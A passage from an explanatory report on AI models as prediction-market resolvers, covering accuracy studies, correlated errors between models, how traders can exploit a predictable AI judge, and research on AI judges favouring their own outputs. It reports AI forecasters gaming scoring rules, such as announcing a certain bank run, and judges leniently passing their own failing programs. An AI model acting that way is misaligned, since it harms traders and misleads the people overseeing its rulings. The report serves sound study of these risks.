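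The committees have rarely needed that panel. In one of their most closely watched cases, the European committee decided unanimously on March 1, 2012 that Greece's debt restructuring had not yet triggered payouts. Eight days later, after Greece had forced reluctant bondholders to take part, it ruled, again unanimously, that payouts were due. Some of the firms probably stood to lose money on each ruling, though outsiders can't verify this because the committees publish each firm's votes but not its positions.

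That record is better than UMA's, and the committees' design partly explains why. The firms vote under their own names, each has one vote regardless of its wealth, and an opposing minority can send the question to people outside the market. Dealers also trade with one another every day, so a firm that ruled dishonestly would have to keep doing business with the others. But unanimous votes are weak evidence of honesty when the answer is clear, and nobody can examine the committees as the *Journal* examined UMA without knowing the firms' positions.

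In 2024 the law firm Linklaters published a review of the committees' structure, commissioned by the industry amid worries that too few firms were willing to serve. Among other changes, it recommended opening the committees to independent members. This runs into the same difficulty Scout raised about UMA, because the people who understand a default best are mostly those who trade on it. Independent members would have to know enough to rule and be willing to serve without the business that gives dealers a reason to take part.

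### What carries over to AI resolvers

LIBOR is the closest human parallel to one company running both a trading agent and a resolver. The submitters had no bets of their own, but they still gave answers that suited colleagues who did. For the same reason, denying the resolver a trading account would not be enough. The company would also have to keep its trading side from writing the resolver's prompt, choosing its sources or sending it messages.

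Fixing the prompt before trading starts would prevent most requests like those traders made to LIBOR submitters. It wouldn't prevent what happened with Trump and Xi if the prompt told the judge to follow the platform's clarifications. The platform could still steer the verdict by issuing a one-sentence clarification, and the model would be following its instructions. To keep the judge's instructions fixed, the platform would also have to issue no clarifications, or none after trading begins.

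A model has no bonus to earn or reputation among dealers to lose, so the incentives that tempted and restrained human traders don't affect it directly. They do affect its operator, whom a regulator can fine. Researchers can also rerun a model on the same contract with a different trading position in its instructions, or with none, which they can't do with a UMA voter. Such reruns bear directly on the question that the *Barron's* figures leave open.

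The credit committees' 80% rule is poorly suited to AI systems. Agreement among 12 of 15 firms is meaningful because the firms have different positions and form their own views of the evidence. Copies of one model would reach 80% agreement far too easily, just as they would collect payments for matching each other's answers.

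## How accurate AI resolvers are and how often models make the same mistakes

Agreement among models is good evidence for an answer only if the models are usually right and rarely wrong on the same questions. Kota tested both conditions on real contracts by having three models resolve 1,189 questions from Kalshi. The markets had closed in or after May 2025, late enough that the models should not have seen the answers in training. A search engine found up to ten sources per question, published no later than a day after the market resolved. Every model received the same sources.

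### Three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions

Two of the models were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The third was from OpenAI, but it's unclear which one, because Kota names GPT-5 nano in the methods section and GPT-4o in the results tables.

| Resolver | Questions resolved correctly |
|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 59.0% |
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
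| Majority vote of the three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat DeepSeek by one percentage point, or 12 questions, which could easily be luck. Kota calls this gain significant, but the published tests compare the voting methods only with each other and with the debate, not with DeepSeek. The 1,189 questions also come from only 703 markets, and models tend to get questions from the same market right or wrong together, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,189.

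Much stronger models have come out since, so 83% probably understates the accuracy a market could achieve now. The weighted vote's accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 93% on sports questions and 91% on election questions to 66% on cryptocurrency questions and 58% on questions about companies.

The paper's counts don't fit Kota's explanation for the debate's poor result, which is that confident but mistaken models talked the others out of correct answers. The models gave 3,567 answers in total and changed only 88 during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. They were already less accurate before they read each other's arguments. When all three agreed from the start, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the ordinary vote. The debate used different prompts from the vote, which may explain some of the difference.

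### Wrong on the same questions

If three models were each right 82% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority answer would be right about 91% of the time (0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18). Kota's majority was right only 83% of the time, because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. Llama was wrong on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong, compared with 19% of questions overall.

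Error correlation is 0 if two models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same questions. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.69 among Kota's three pairs of models. All three models were wrong on the same 114 questions, compared with about seven if their mistakes had been unrelated.

One of Kota's examples is a contract on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The sources put the House bill's cuts at about $625 billion and said the Senate's version would cut over $200 billion more. All three models interpreted the figures correctly, but they answered "no" instead of the correct "yes" because no source stated that a bill had become law.

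Other shared mistakes had more to do with the search engine. For a contract on whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, it returned ten articles that listed hosts but left him out. All three models answered "no", as a careful person with the same articles might have done. Giving every model the same sources raises the correlation between their errors, and models that searched for themselves might share fewer. But a market that fixes its judges' sources in advance, as Hall proposes, would raise the correlation in much the same way as Kota's experiment did.

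### Other accuracy tests

Wen and colleagues tested models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, which should be harder. They ran each model three times on every question and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each agreed with UMA on 88% to 90% of the questions. GPT-4o agreed on 78%, and a version of it built for web search agreed on 71%. GPT-4o was also the least consistent, giving the same answer in all three runs on 64% of questions, compared with 96% for Qwen Max.

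The models were graded against UMA's rulings, so a model that answered "no" on a contract like the one about the Ukraine minerals deal would have been marked wrong, even though nobody had signed anything. The models could also have looked up the result. Their prompt told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model with web search can still find later articles. Some of the questions may also have been fairly easy, since markets needed only one dispute to be included, even if nobody challenged the second proposal.

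Companies that build AI oracles have published their own accuracy figures. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that a system using GPT-4o matched 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, including 99.7% in sports, 85.0% in cryptocurrency and 84.3% in politics. Chainlink tested only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which tend to get more press coverage. Kota adds that Chainlink didn't exclude events the model might have read about in training.

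UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) reports that its Optimistic Truth Bot was about 78% accurate across all markets, below the 90% that Kota quotes. Accuracy was about 95% excluding cases that were ambiguous or that the bot answered too early. An earlier prototype was about 60% accurate. At that time the bot only published suggestions, and people still proposed the answers that counted.

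The bot's accuracy also partly reflects what traders already believe. According to *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025), a checking step rejects any answer with a market-implied probability of 15% or less, which catches errors such as a faulty data feed. If such a bot settled markets, a trader could delay the right answer by pushing the price of the wrong outcome to 85 cents.

### A benchmark resolved by its best forecaster

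The best result comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about late 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question. If they disagreed, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 joined as a tiebreaker. A human expert then checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that should have been cancelled. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be between about 2% and 10%.

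This is higher than Kota's 83% only partly because the models are newer. The agents could also do their own searches, and Bosse and colleagues had kept only questions that a checking agent rated as almost certain to be resolvable automatically. Traders' questions don't go through such a filter. The answer was also "no" for 71% of the questions, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate here than on Kota's set.

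Gemini 3 Pro did most of the resolving in this benchmark and also ranked first as a forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 to GPT-5's 0.149. Its own mistakes as a resolver probably don't account for that lead. If Gemini forecasts *p* and GPT-5 forecasts *q*, wrongly resolving a question as "yes" shifts the gap between their scores on it by 2(*p* − *q*) in Gemini's favour. If 2% of questions were resolved the wrong way, the average shift on those questions would have to be 0.75 to produce a gap of 0.015. Gemini's forecasts on them would have to be about 38 percentage points closer to the wrong answer than GPT-5's, on average.

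The experiment also shows that the choice of resolver matters. One question asked whether a US agency had listed certain grants on its website within a set period. Gemini checked the current page, found a "last updated" date within that period and accepted it as evidence. Opus either judged that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page, depending on its prompt. All five cancellations among the 1,499 questions came from Opus, and Gemini would have cancelled none.

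### How many independent votes a group of models is worth

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with small markets in which every trader was a language model. In the main experiment, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B started with $100 each and traded on pairs of answers, one true and one false. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A trader bought an answer when its confidence in that answer was higher than the price.

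The average error correlation between two copies was 0.70. To find out what ten such traders are worth, suppose each one's error has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of *N* traders is then

σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

If the errors were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/*N*. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally reliable:

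*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For ten copies this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding copies hardly helps, because the result never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 1.43, however large *N* becomes. The experiment matched this prediction. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether the market had 5 traders or 40, while a single copy alone scored 70%.

Mixing models helped more. Across four families of small open models, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies of one model are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or 1.4, independent traders, and ten different models to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.40), or 2.2. Adding more traders can raise these numbers only to about 1.5 and 2.5. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, had a similar but smaller effect, lowering the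 correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the problem to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that steers a model towards answers that raters prefer. In one model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a market that used models without it would give up some accuracy.

These numbers may not apply directly to resolvers, because the models were small, couldn't search the web and answered trivia questions instead of ruling on events. TruthfulQA may also exaggerate shared errors, because it targets false beliefs that are common in the text models learn from. But Kota's larger models were no more independent when they were given evidence and ruled on real contracts. Their average correlation was 0.60, so by the same formula the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2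 × 0.60), or about 1.4 independent resolvers, even though they came from three developers.

### Copies, relatives and strangers

Three other studies compared models from the same family with models from different families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models on general knowledge, mathematics and science tests, and extended part of the work to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open models as they judged whether claims were true. For the comparison of families, they took each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer.

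| Study | Models compared | Correlation within the group | Correlation between different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Copies of one model | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Kohli | Models from one family | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, easier tests | Models from one family | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder test | Models from one family | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Models from one family | 0.36 | 0.26 |

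Correlations can be compared within a row but not between rows, because they depend on the questions. Copies of one model are much more correlated than models from different families. The difference between models from the same family and models from different families is much smaller. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A rule that kept traders from using the resolver's exact model would therefore prevent a good deal of shared error, but extending it to the whole family would add little.

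Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier and much larger survey, found a similar pattern. It covered about 350 models and measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. In the largest dataset, that rate was about seven percentage points higher when both models had the same developer. The rate was also higher among more accurate models, so better resolvers may share a larger proportion of the mistakes they still make. This tendency is harder to notice in a yes-or-no market, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

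Models' errors are even more correlated when they forecast. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if two perfect forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 70 points without either having made a mistake. The human figures come from a separate study, which makes the comparison less certain. Resolvers' errors are easier to interpret, since there is usually a right answer to find.

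### Why less correlation may not mean fewer shared mistakes

Markets lose money when all their resolvers accept the same false answer, and correlation is only one of the things that determine how often this happens. Gorbett and colleagues give the formula for two models. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

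*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose a market uses a resolver that accepts 10% of false claims and adds a second model to check it. If the second model is from the same family, with the same error rate and an error correlation of 0.36, both models would wrongly accept the same claim in 0.01 + 0.36 × 0.09, or 4.2%, of cases where the claim is false. An equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would lower that to 3.3%. But if the model from the other family accepted 15% of false claims, the shared error rate would be 4.3%, so changing family would not reduce shared mistakes.

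Similarly, pairing models from different families in the experiment lowered the correlation, but only reduced the rate of shared false acceptances from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under a second way of reading the models' verdicts, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A platform choosing a second resolver should therefore consider the resolver's accuracy before its developer.

Larger panels are also limited because, as Chen points out, no vote can produce a right answer that none of the members gave. A panel's accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of questions that at least one member gets right. In Kota's experiment, all three models were wrong on the same 114 of 1,189 questions (9.6%), so no way of counting their votes could have exceeded 90.4% accuracy.

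Adding models to a panel lowers the share of questions that every member gets wrong, but not to zero. All 67 of Chen's models failed on 5.2% of the problems in one set of competition mathematics. This was more than twice the rate that correlations between pairs of models would predict, so a platform that had measured every pair would still underestimate how often the whole panel fails. However, the 5.2% represents only 17 problems.

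### What a panel of several families buys

A panel doesn't reliably give better answers than its best member. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 1.9 when only one judge was chosen from each model family. The majority of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On two further sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a platform may not know in advance which model will be best, and a panel protects it from picking a bad one. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the best and worst models were 18 points apart.

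The panel is mainly useful for identifying doubtful questions. When Kota's models split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time, so those were good questions to send to people. Unanimous answers given with above-median confidence covered 47% of all questions and were right 97.87% of the time. The other unanimous answers were right 75% of the time.

The table applies different escalation rules to Kota's results. It assumes that people make no mistakes and need 13 minutes per question, the average Bosse and colleagues measured for careful checking with AI assistance.

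| Questions sent to people | Number sent | Wrong answers left | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 203 | 0 |
| Those on which the models split | 211 | 114 | 46 |
| Splits and less confident unanimous answers | 626 | 12 | 136 |
| All | 1,189 | 0 | 258 |

Sending people only the questions on which the models split leaves more than half of the errors uncorrected, because the models made those errors unanimously. The third rule works far better but gives people over half the questions. It may also work less well in use than it did here, because Kota set the threshold between high and low confidence on the same questions used to test the rule. A platform would have to set its threshold on old questions and apply it to new ones.

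High confidence, like agreement between models, doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and Claude gave the same wrong answer, they tended to be confident in it. The sample is too small to establish how common this is. Kohli's larger sample gives stronger evidence of shared mistakes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

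A platform also can't rely on a contract's wording to predict which questions will need people to resolve them. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 contracts, half of which traders had later disputed, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gorbett and colleagues detect some unanimous errors without knowing the correct answers by asking the models about each claim and its opposite. If two models accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must both be wrong about one of them. A market could ask its panel whether a deal was signed before April and, separately, whether no deal was signed before April. The check misses errors when models consistently accept the false version and reject the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other. Depending on the dataset,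 it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

People share mistakes too. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are worth between four and six independent votes on the same sentences. That estimate is probably too high, because the "right" answer was whatever most of the 100 people who labelled each sentence said. Even so, it suggests a human jury would add information that a few more models would not, as long as its members don't simply adopt the models' answer.

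A platform would also have to check some unanimous answers to find the errors that all its models share, which a trader running any one of those models might foresee. Buterin's random spot checks would do this. Checking 100 of Kota's 978 unanimous answers would have taken about 22 hours and found around 12 mistakes. That is enough to estimate roughly how often the panel's unanimous answers are wrong, and the platform could then check more answers in the subjects where the mistakes were concentrated.

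## What a trader gains from using the same model as the resolver

Traders who use the resolver's model can profit from its mistakes without collusion. Their gain depends on how well they can predict its rulings and how many other traders can do the same.

### A contract that could go either way

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power. The contract counted him as out of power if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which, read literally, might cover missing a key meeting because he was stuck in a lift for half an hour. Thousands of markets resolve every month, so at least one is likely to depend on a case like this.

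Suppose such a contract trades at 60 cents. Everyone knows the facts, but informed people split evenly on whether they amount to a "yes". A trader runs the committed judge's model on the contract ten times, each time with a different selection of news articles, and gets "yes" nine times. If that is a fair estimate of how the judge will rule, buying at 60 cents earns an average of

0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30 cents

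per contract, or $300 on 1,000 contracts. The people on the other side of those trades lose the same amount. The trader understands the event no better than they do, and the judge has no information about the trader. The trader may not even know which model the judge is. An agent built on the same model would probably put "yes" near 90% anyway, and buy.

A trader could afford to try this on every open contract. Ten runs on each of 3,000 contracts would cost $150 at half a cent per run, which is roughly what Kota says UMA's bot costs. On average, a single purchase of 500 contracts like the one above would recover that amount.

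If everyone can run the judge, traders will keep buying until the price reaches about 90 cents. Running the judge then earns nothing, but the price forecasts the judge's verdict instead of the event. Outsiders will read 90 cents as near-certainty about a question that informed people consider a toss-up. In the market that Freeman and colleagues designed, an even split among arbiters pays 50 cents, so the price can reveal disagreement that a single judge's verdict hides.

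### Public and private judges

If the model is open and the prompt is published, anyone can look for the 30 cents, so competition should shrink it quickly. If the model is private, the price may stay near 60 cents, and the owner can collect on one contract after another until their buying moves the price or other traders notice. Keeping the resolver secret makes it harder to mislead with planted text but gives its owner an advantage over every other trader.

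UMA's human voters created a similar advantage. According to Polymarket Guide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy*, an unofficial account from about August 2025, the main question for traders was "what will UMA decide?" UMA relied heavily on precedents that only a small group of insiders knew, and even Polymarket was often unsure how UMA worked. Polymarket then began issuing more clarifications itself, but it had no public archive of past decisions, and traders had to guess whether it would clarify at all. A public model that anyone can test would be fairer than either arrangement.

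Models can also help traders predict how human resolvers will rule. The best model that Wen and colleagues tested agreed with UMA on just under 90% of disputes. A trader who paid an average of 80 cents for the side the model chose would have made 9.6 cents per contract, while one who paid an average of 90 cents would have lost slightly. The study didn't include market prices, so it doesn't show which average is more realistic.

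A trader who runs the same model as the judge gains more if the judge is reproducible, as Bankless wanted. If the same model, prompt and articles always produce the same verdict, a trader who guesses the articles correctly can run the model and know the verdict in advance. In the example, a trader who knew the verdict would be "yes" would be sure of making 40 cents, instead of making 30 on average.

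A platform could draw the judge at random from several public models after trading closes, much as Freeman and colleagues suggest for human arbiters. If five models would say "yes" with probabilities of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, a $1 contract is worth 50 cents, and running just one of them helps a trader little. But if all five probabilities are near 90%, the random draw makes little difference.

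### Profiting from shared mistakes

Suppose a judge settles 1,000 yes-or-no contracts and gets 170 wrong, about the error rate of Kota's panel. Several traders each buy one side of every contract at 50 cents. The first also gets 170 wrong, including about 128 (75%) of the contracts that the judge gets wrong, and it collects on those because its answers match the judge's. The second is equally accurate, but its errors are unrelated to the judge's, so it collects on only about 29 (17%) of the contracts that the judge gets wrong.

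| Trader | Correct about the event | Judge's mistakes that pay the trader | Contracts that pay in total | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares 75% of the judge's errors | 830 | 128 | 915 | $415 |
| Makes unrelated errors | 830 | 29 | 718 | $218 |
| Always gives the judge's answer | 830 | 170 | 1,000 | $500 |
| Is never wrong about the event | 1,000 | 0 | 830 | $330 |

The trader who is wrong about the event 17% of the time but shares most of the judge's errors earns $85 more than the trader who is never wrong about the event.

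The 75% is realistic for Kota's models, which shared between 63% and 77% of one another's mistakes. They came from different developers, so a trader may not need the judge's exact model to benefit. But they were judging past events from identical articles. Traders who bet months ahead are wrong mostly because the future is uncertain, and sharing a model with the judge doesn't help with that. The advantage should be largest after the event and before the resolution, when only the ruling is left to predict. By then, the clear-cut contracts no longer trade at 50 cents, so the table overstates the profits on most of them.

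A bad transcript can lead a trader's agent and the judge to make the same mistake. UMA (2025) describes a market on how many times Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally. Its Optimistic Truth Bot got 72% of such markets right, excluding those it should have called "too early", partly because transcripts are often poor. If the agent and the judge both use a transcript that leaves out one "steel mill", they get the same wrong count, and the trader wins money from somebody who watched the rally and counted correctly.

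### Mistakes that traders can predict

The judge in all these examples can be credibly neutral in Gensyn's sense, but traders can still study it and pick the contracts it is likely to get wrong.

Some of the mistakes in Kota's experiment followed a pattern that a trader could learn. One contract asked whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between March 19, 2025 and January 1, 2026. It did, but the search engine returned ten forecasts from 2023 and 2024 and no actual index values. All three models answered "no" because they took the lack of confirmation as evidence that the index hadn't risen that high. They had made the same mistake about the Medicaid bill.

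A trader who noticed this could look for events that had clearly happened but that the judge's sources might not confirm. Once the index had passed the mark, a "no" contract paying $1 might have cost 2 cents. If the judge had a 10% chance of ruling "no", the contract was worth 10 cents, even to a buyer who knew "no" was false.

Kota's models also ruled inconsistently on related contracts. Of the 703 markets, 486 supplied two questions each, and in 67 of those pairs the panel got one right and the other wrong from the same evidence. Kota warns that traders could exploit these inconsistencies. Suppose two contracts depend on the same fact and both trade at 50 cents. A trader who has run the judge on both and expects it to contradict itself can buy "yes" on one and "no" on the other for $1. If the judge rules as expected, the trader collects $2.

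Gensyn argues that AI settlement makes failures easier to understand, because people can trace a bad ruling to a specific prompt, model and run. This helps people audit an AI judge after a mistake, but it also helps traders test the judge beforehand.

### When the judge reads the market

A judge stops being neutral if it takes traders' activity into account. According to Gensyn, the hosted judges on Delphi can search the web while they settle a market, so they may find market prices. At one point, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* put the chance of a value between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion at 65.5%. A judge looking for the valuation could find that page, or a news story that quoted the odds, and treat traders' bets as evidence. Only $67,976 had changed hands on that range, so a trader could probably have moved its price fairly cheaply.

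*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), by Rasooly and Rozzi, uses a model and a large field experiment to study how long the effects of price manipulation last. In the model, later traders partly reverse the manipulation. In practice, according to the summary in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023), manipulated prices could persist for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and little volume. A manipulator would need the price to hold only until the judge ran.

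Some resolvers use prices on purpose. UMA's bot rejected answers that strongly conflicted with market prices. According to UMA, after four failed attempts to find an acceptable answer, the bot marked the question "too early" and waited five minutes before trying again. UMA was also looking into starting the bot automatically once the odds passed a threshold. If such a bot settled markets, traders could influence both when it ruled and which answers it accepted by moving the price. Human voters did something similar. Polymarket Guide reports that UMA treated the price as a guide to how people thought a market should resolve.

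A platform can easily block prediction markets' own websites from a judge's searches, but blocking every article that mentions the odds is harder. Limiting the searches to a short list of official sources would solve most of the problem, but the judge would then miss any evidence published elsewhere.

### When a forecast settles its own question

Economists and computer scientists call it outcome manipulation when people who have bet on an event act to change it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for ways to reward forecasters without giving them a reason to do harm. An engineer who has bet on an early software release may work harder, which the company would welcome, but one who has bet on a late release may slow the work down. With *n* forecasters, removing the harmful incentives can cost up to *n* times as much,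 so a $1,000 scheme with ten forecasters might cost $10,000. A resolver with a bet can cheat more easily than the engineer, because it can change the ruling without changing the event.

Sometimes the forecast alone is enough to change the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. When the AI announces a probability *p*, the actual probability of a run becomes

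*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

A fixed point is a forecast that equals the probability it produces. There are three here, at 10%, 60% and 90%, and all are honest forecasts. The table also shows the expected Brier score, where lower is better.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
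| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI scores best by announcing that a run on the bank is certain. That overstates the risk and makes a run very likely, when an honest forecast of 10% would probably have avoided one.

Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some rules keep the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the probability it produces. But such rules might require paying millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no rule can keep the two that close in general. In simulations with the Brier score, the best-scoring forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

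A judge that reads prices can create the same kind of loop. If its chance of ruling "yes" depended on the price through the bank-run formula, a contract trading at 75 cents would be worth about 77 cents, and traders would bid it up towards 90. A contract trading at 50 cents would be worth about 48 and would fall towards 10. Two markets with identical facts could end with opposite verdicts because they opened at different prices.

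In the extreme case, a forecaster resolves its own question and nobody checks. If it forecasts 99% and rules "yes", or forecasts 1% and rules "no", its Brier score is 0.0001. A careful forecast of 60% can do no better than 0.16. Any confident forecast scores well as long as the ruling agrees with it, so the score no longer rewards being right. This can happen without cheating, because a model that misreads a report when it forecasts may misread it again when it resolves, and earn a near-perfect score for a false answer.

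Splitting the forecasting among many traders limits each one's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader is small, the market's forecast stays close to a fixed point. But an operator with thousands of copies of a model can still act as one large trader. A fixed point can also be far from what the evidence supports.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) identifies another condition for markets that settle on their own forecasts, like the one Srinivasan and colleagues proposed. These markets reward truthful reports only if the forecasters had the same beliefs before seeing any private evidence (a common prior). Copies of one model probably come closer to this than people do, though they may still confirm one another's mistakes.

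Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers a related problem, in which an adviser steers a decision-maker towards whichever option is easiest to predict. Scoring several advisers against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss, removes the incentive to do this. This scoring wouldn't restrain a forecaster that also resolves the question, because that forecaster could wait for its rival's forecast and then choose whichever ruling gave the rival the lower score.

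### Whether predictability is enough

Hall argues that traders can allow for a predictable judge's errors, and this is mostly right for traders who can run the judge. Once the ambiguous contract reaches 90 cents, they pay what it is worth. Traders who sold at 60 cents without running the judge still lose, although Hall could fairly say they had the chance to test it.

People who use the price as a forecast would have to run the judge too in order to separate the event's probability from traders' guesses about the ruling. In his article for a16z crypto, Hall himself complains that bad resolution turns prices into a "murky mix" of the two.

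A predictable judge also affects what traders choose to research. In the example with 1,000 contracts, a trader with perfect knowledge of the events earned less than one who shared the judge's mistakes. A trader with a limited budget would then do better to spend it on testing the judge than on learning about Lebanese politics, and the price would contain less of the information that outsiders want.

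This matters less when the judge is more accurate. Suppose the judge and the trader each get only 20 of the 1,000 contracts wrong, with the same 75% overlap in their errors. The trader then collects on 990 contracts, while a trader who is always right about the event collects on 980. The advantage from sharing the judge's errors falls from 85 contracts to 10. Better judges and clearer contracts would remove most of this advantage, and the platform wouldn't need to find out which models its traders use.

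Some contracts will stay ambiguous no matter how good the judge is. Before trading opens on these contracts, a platform could run the judge on a range of likely scenarios and publish the rulings. Traders would then start with the same information about the judge, and outsiders could see what the price was a forecast of.

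## Whether models favour their own forecasts or coordinate with their copies

A trader who can predict the resolver's mistakes profits without its help. The danger is greater if the resolver also favours the trader. A model could do so because it finds reasoning like its own convincing, because it knows what it has already forecast or bet, or because it is cooperating with the agent that placed the bet. Researchers have run experiments on all three possibilities, though few involved prediction markets.

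### Judges that grade their own work

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models comparing news summaries tended to prefer their own, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. But a model that wrote the better summary should prefer it, so later researchers needed an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own answer with outside reference judgments, and counts only the difference as bias.

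In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied a task closer to a resolver's, in which 12 models gave yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that a computer could check. In one experiment, each model judged whether programs written by all 12 would pass particular tests. The researchers measured how often each judge passed a program that had actually failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

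| Judge | Correct verdicts | Ratio for its own programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95% | 1.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 92% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was both the most accurate judge and the most lenient towards itself. This is possible because the ratio compares two error rates that may both be low. If GPT-5 wrongly passed 0.5% of other models' failures, a ratio of 20 would mean it wrongly passed 10% of its own. On simpler criteria, such as whether a text avoided commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant.

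To test whether GPT-5's failures are just harder to spot because it is the better programmer, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often the 12 judges ruled on them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest of the four groups. But a model that misunderstands a problem when it writes a program may misunderstand it again when it checks the program, and an average over 12 judges would hide a mistake that only one of them makes. Hiding the author's name would not prevent that kind of error.

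### How much of the preference is just poor judging

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reproduced four earlier experiments with a better control. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than its rival's. A judge that can't identify the better answer will sometimes pick its own by chance, so the researchers replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how often the judge picked the replacement.

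On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own wrong answers about 62% of the time. In the control comparison, it would have picked another model's wrong answers about 43% of the time, which leaves 19 percentage points of possible favouritism. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The effect reversed on the kind of news summaries that started the debate, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to pick their own inferior summaries than another model's.

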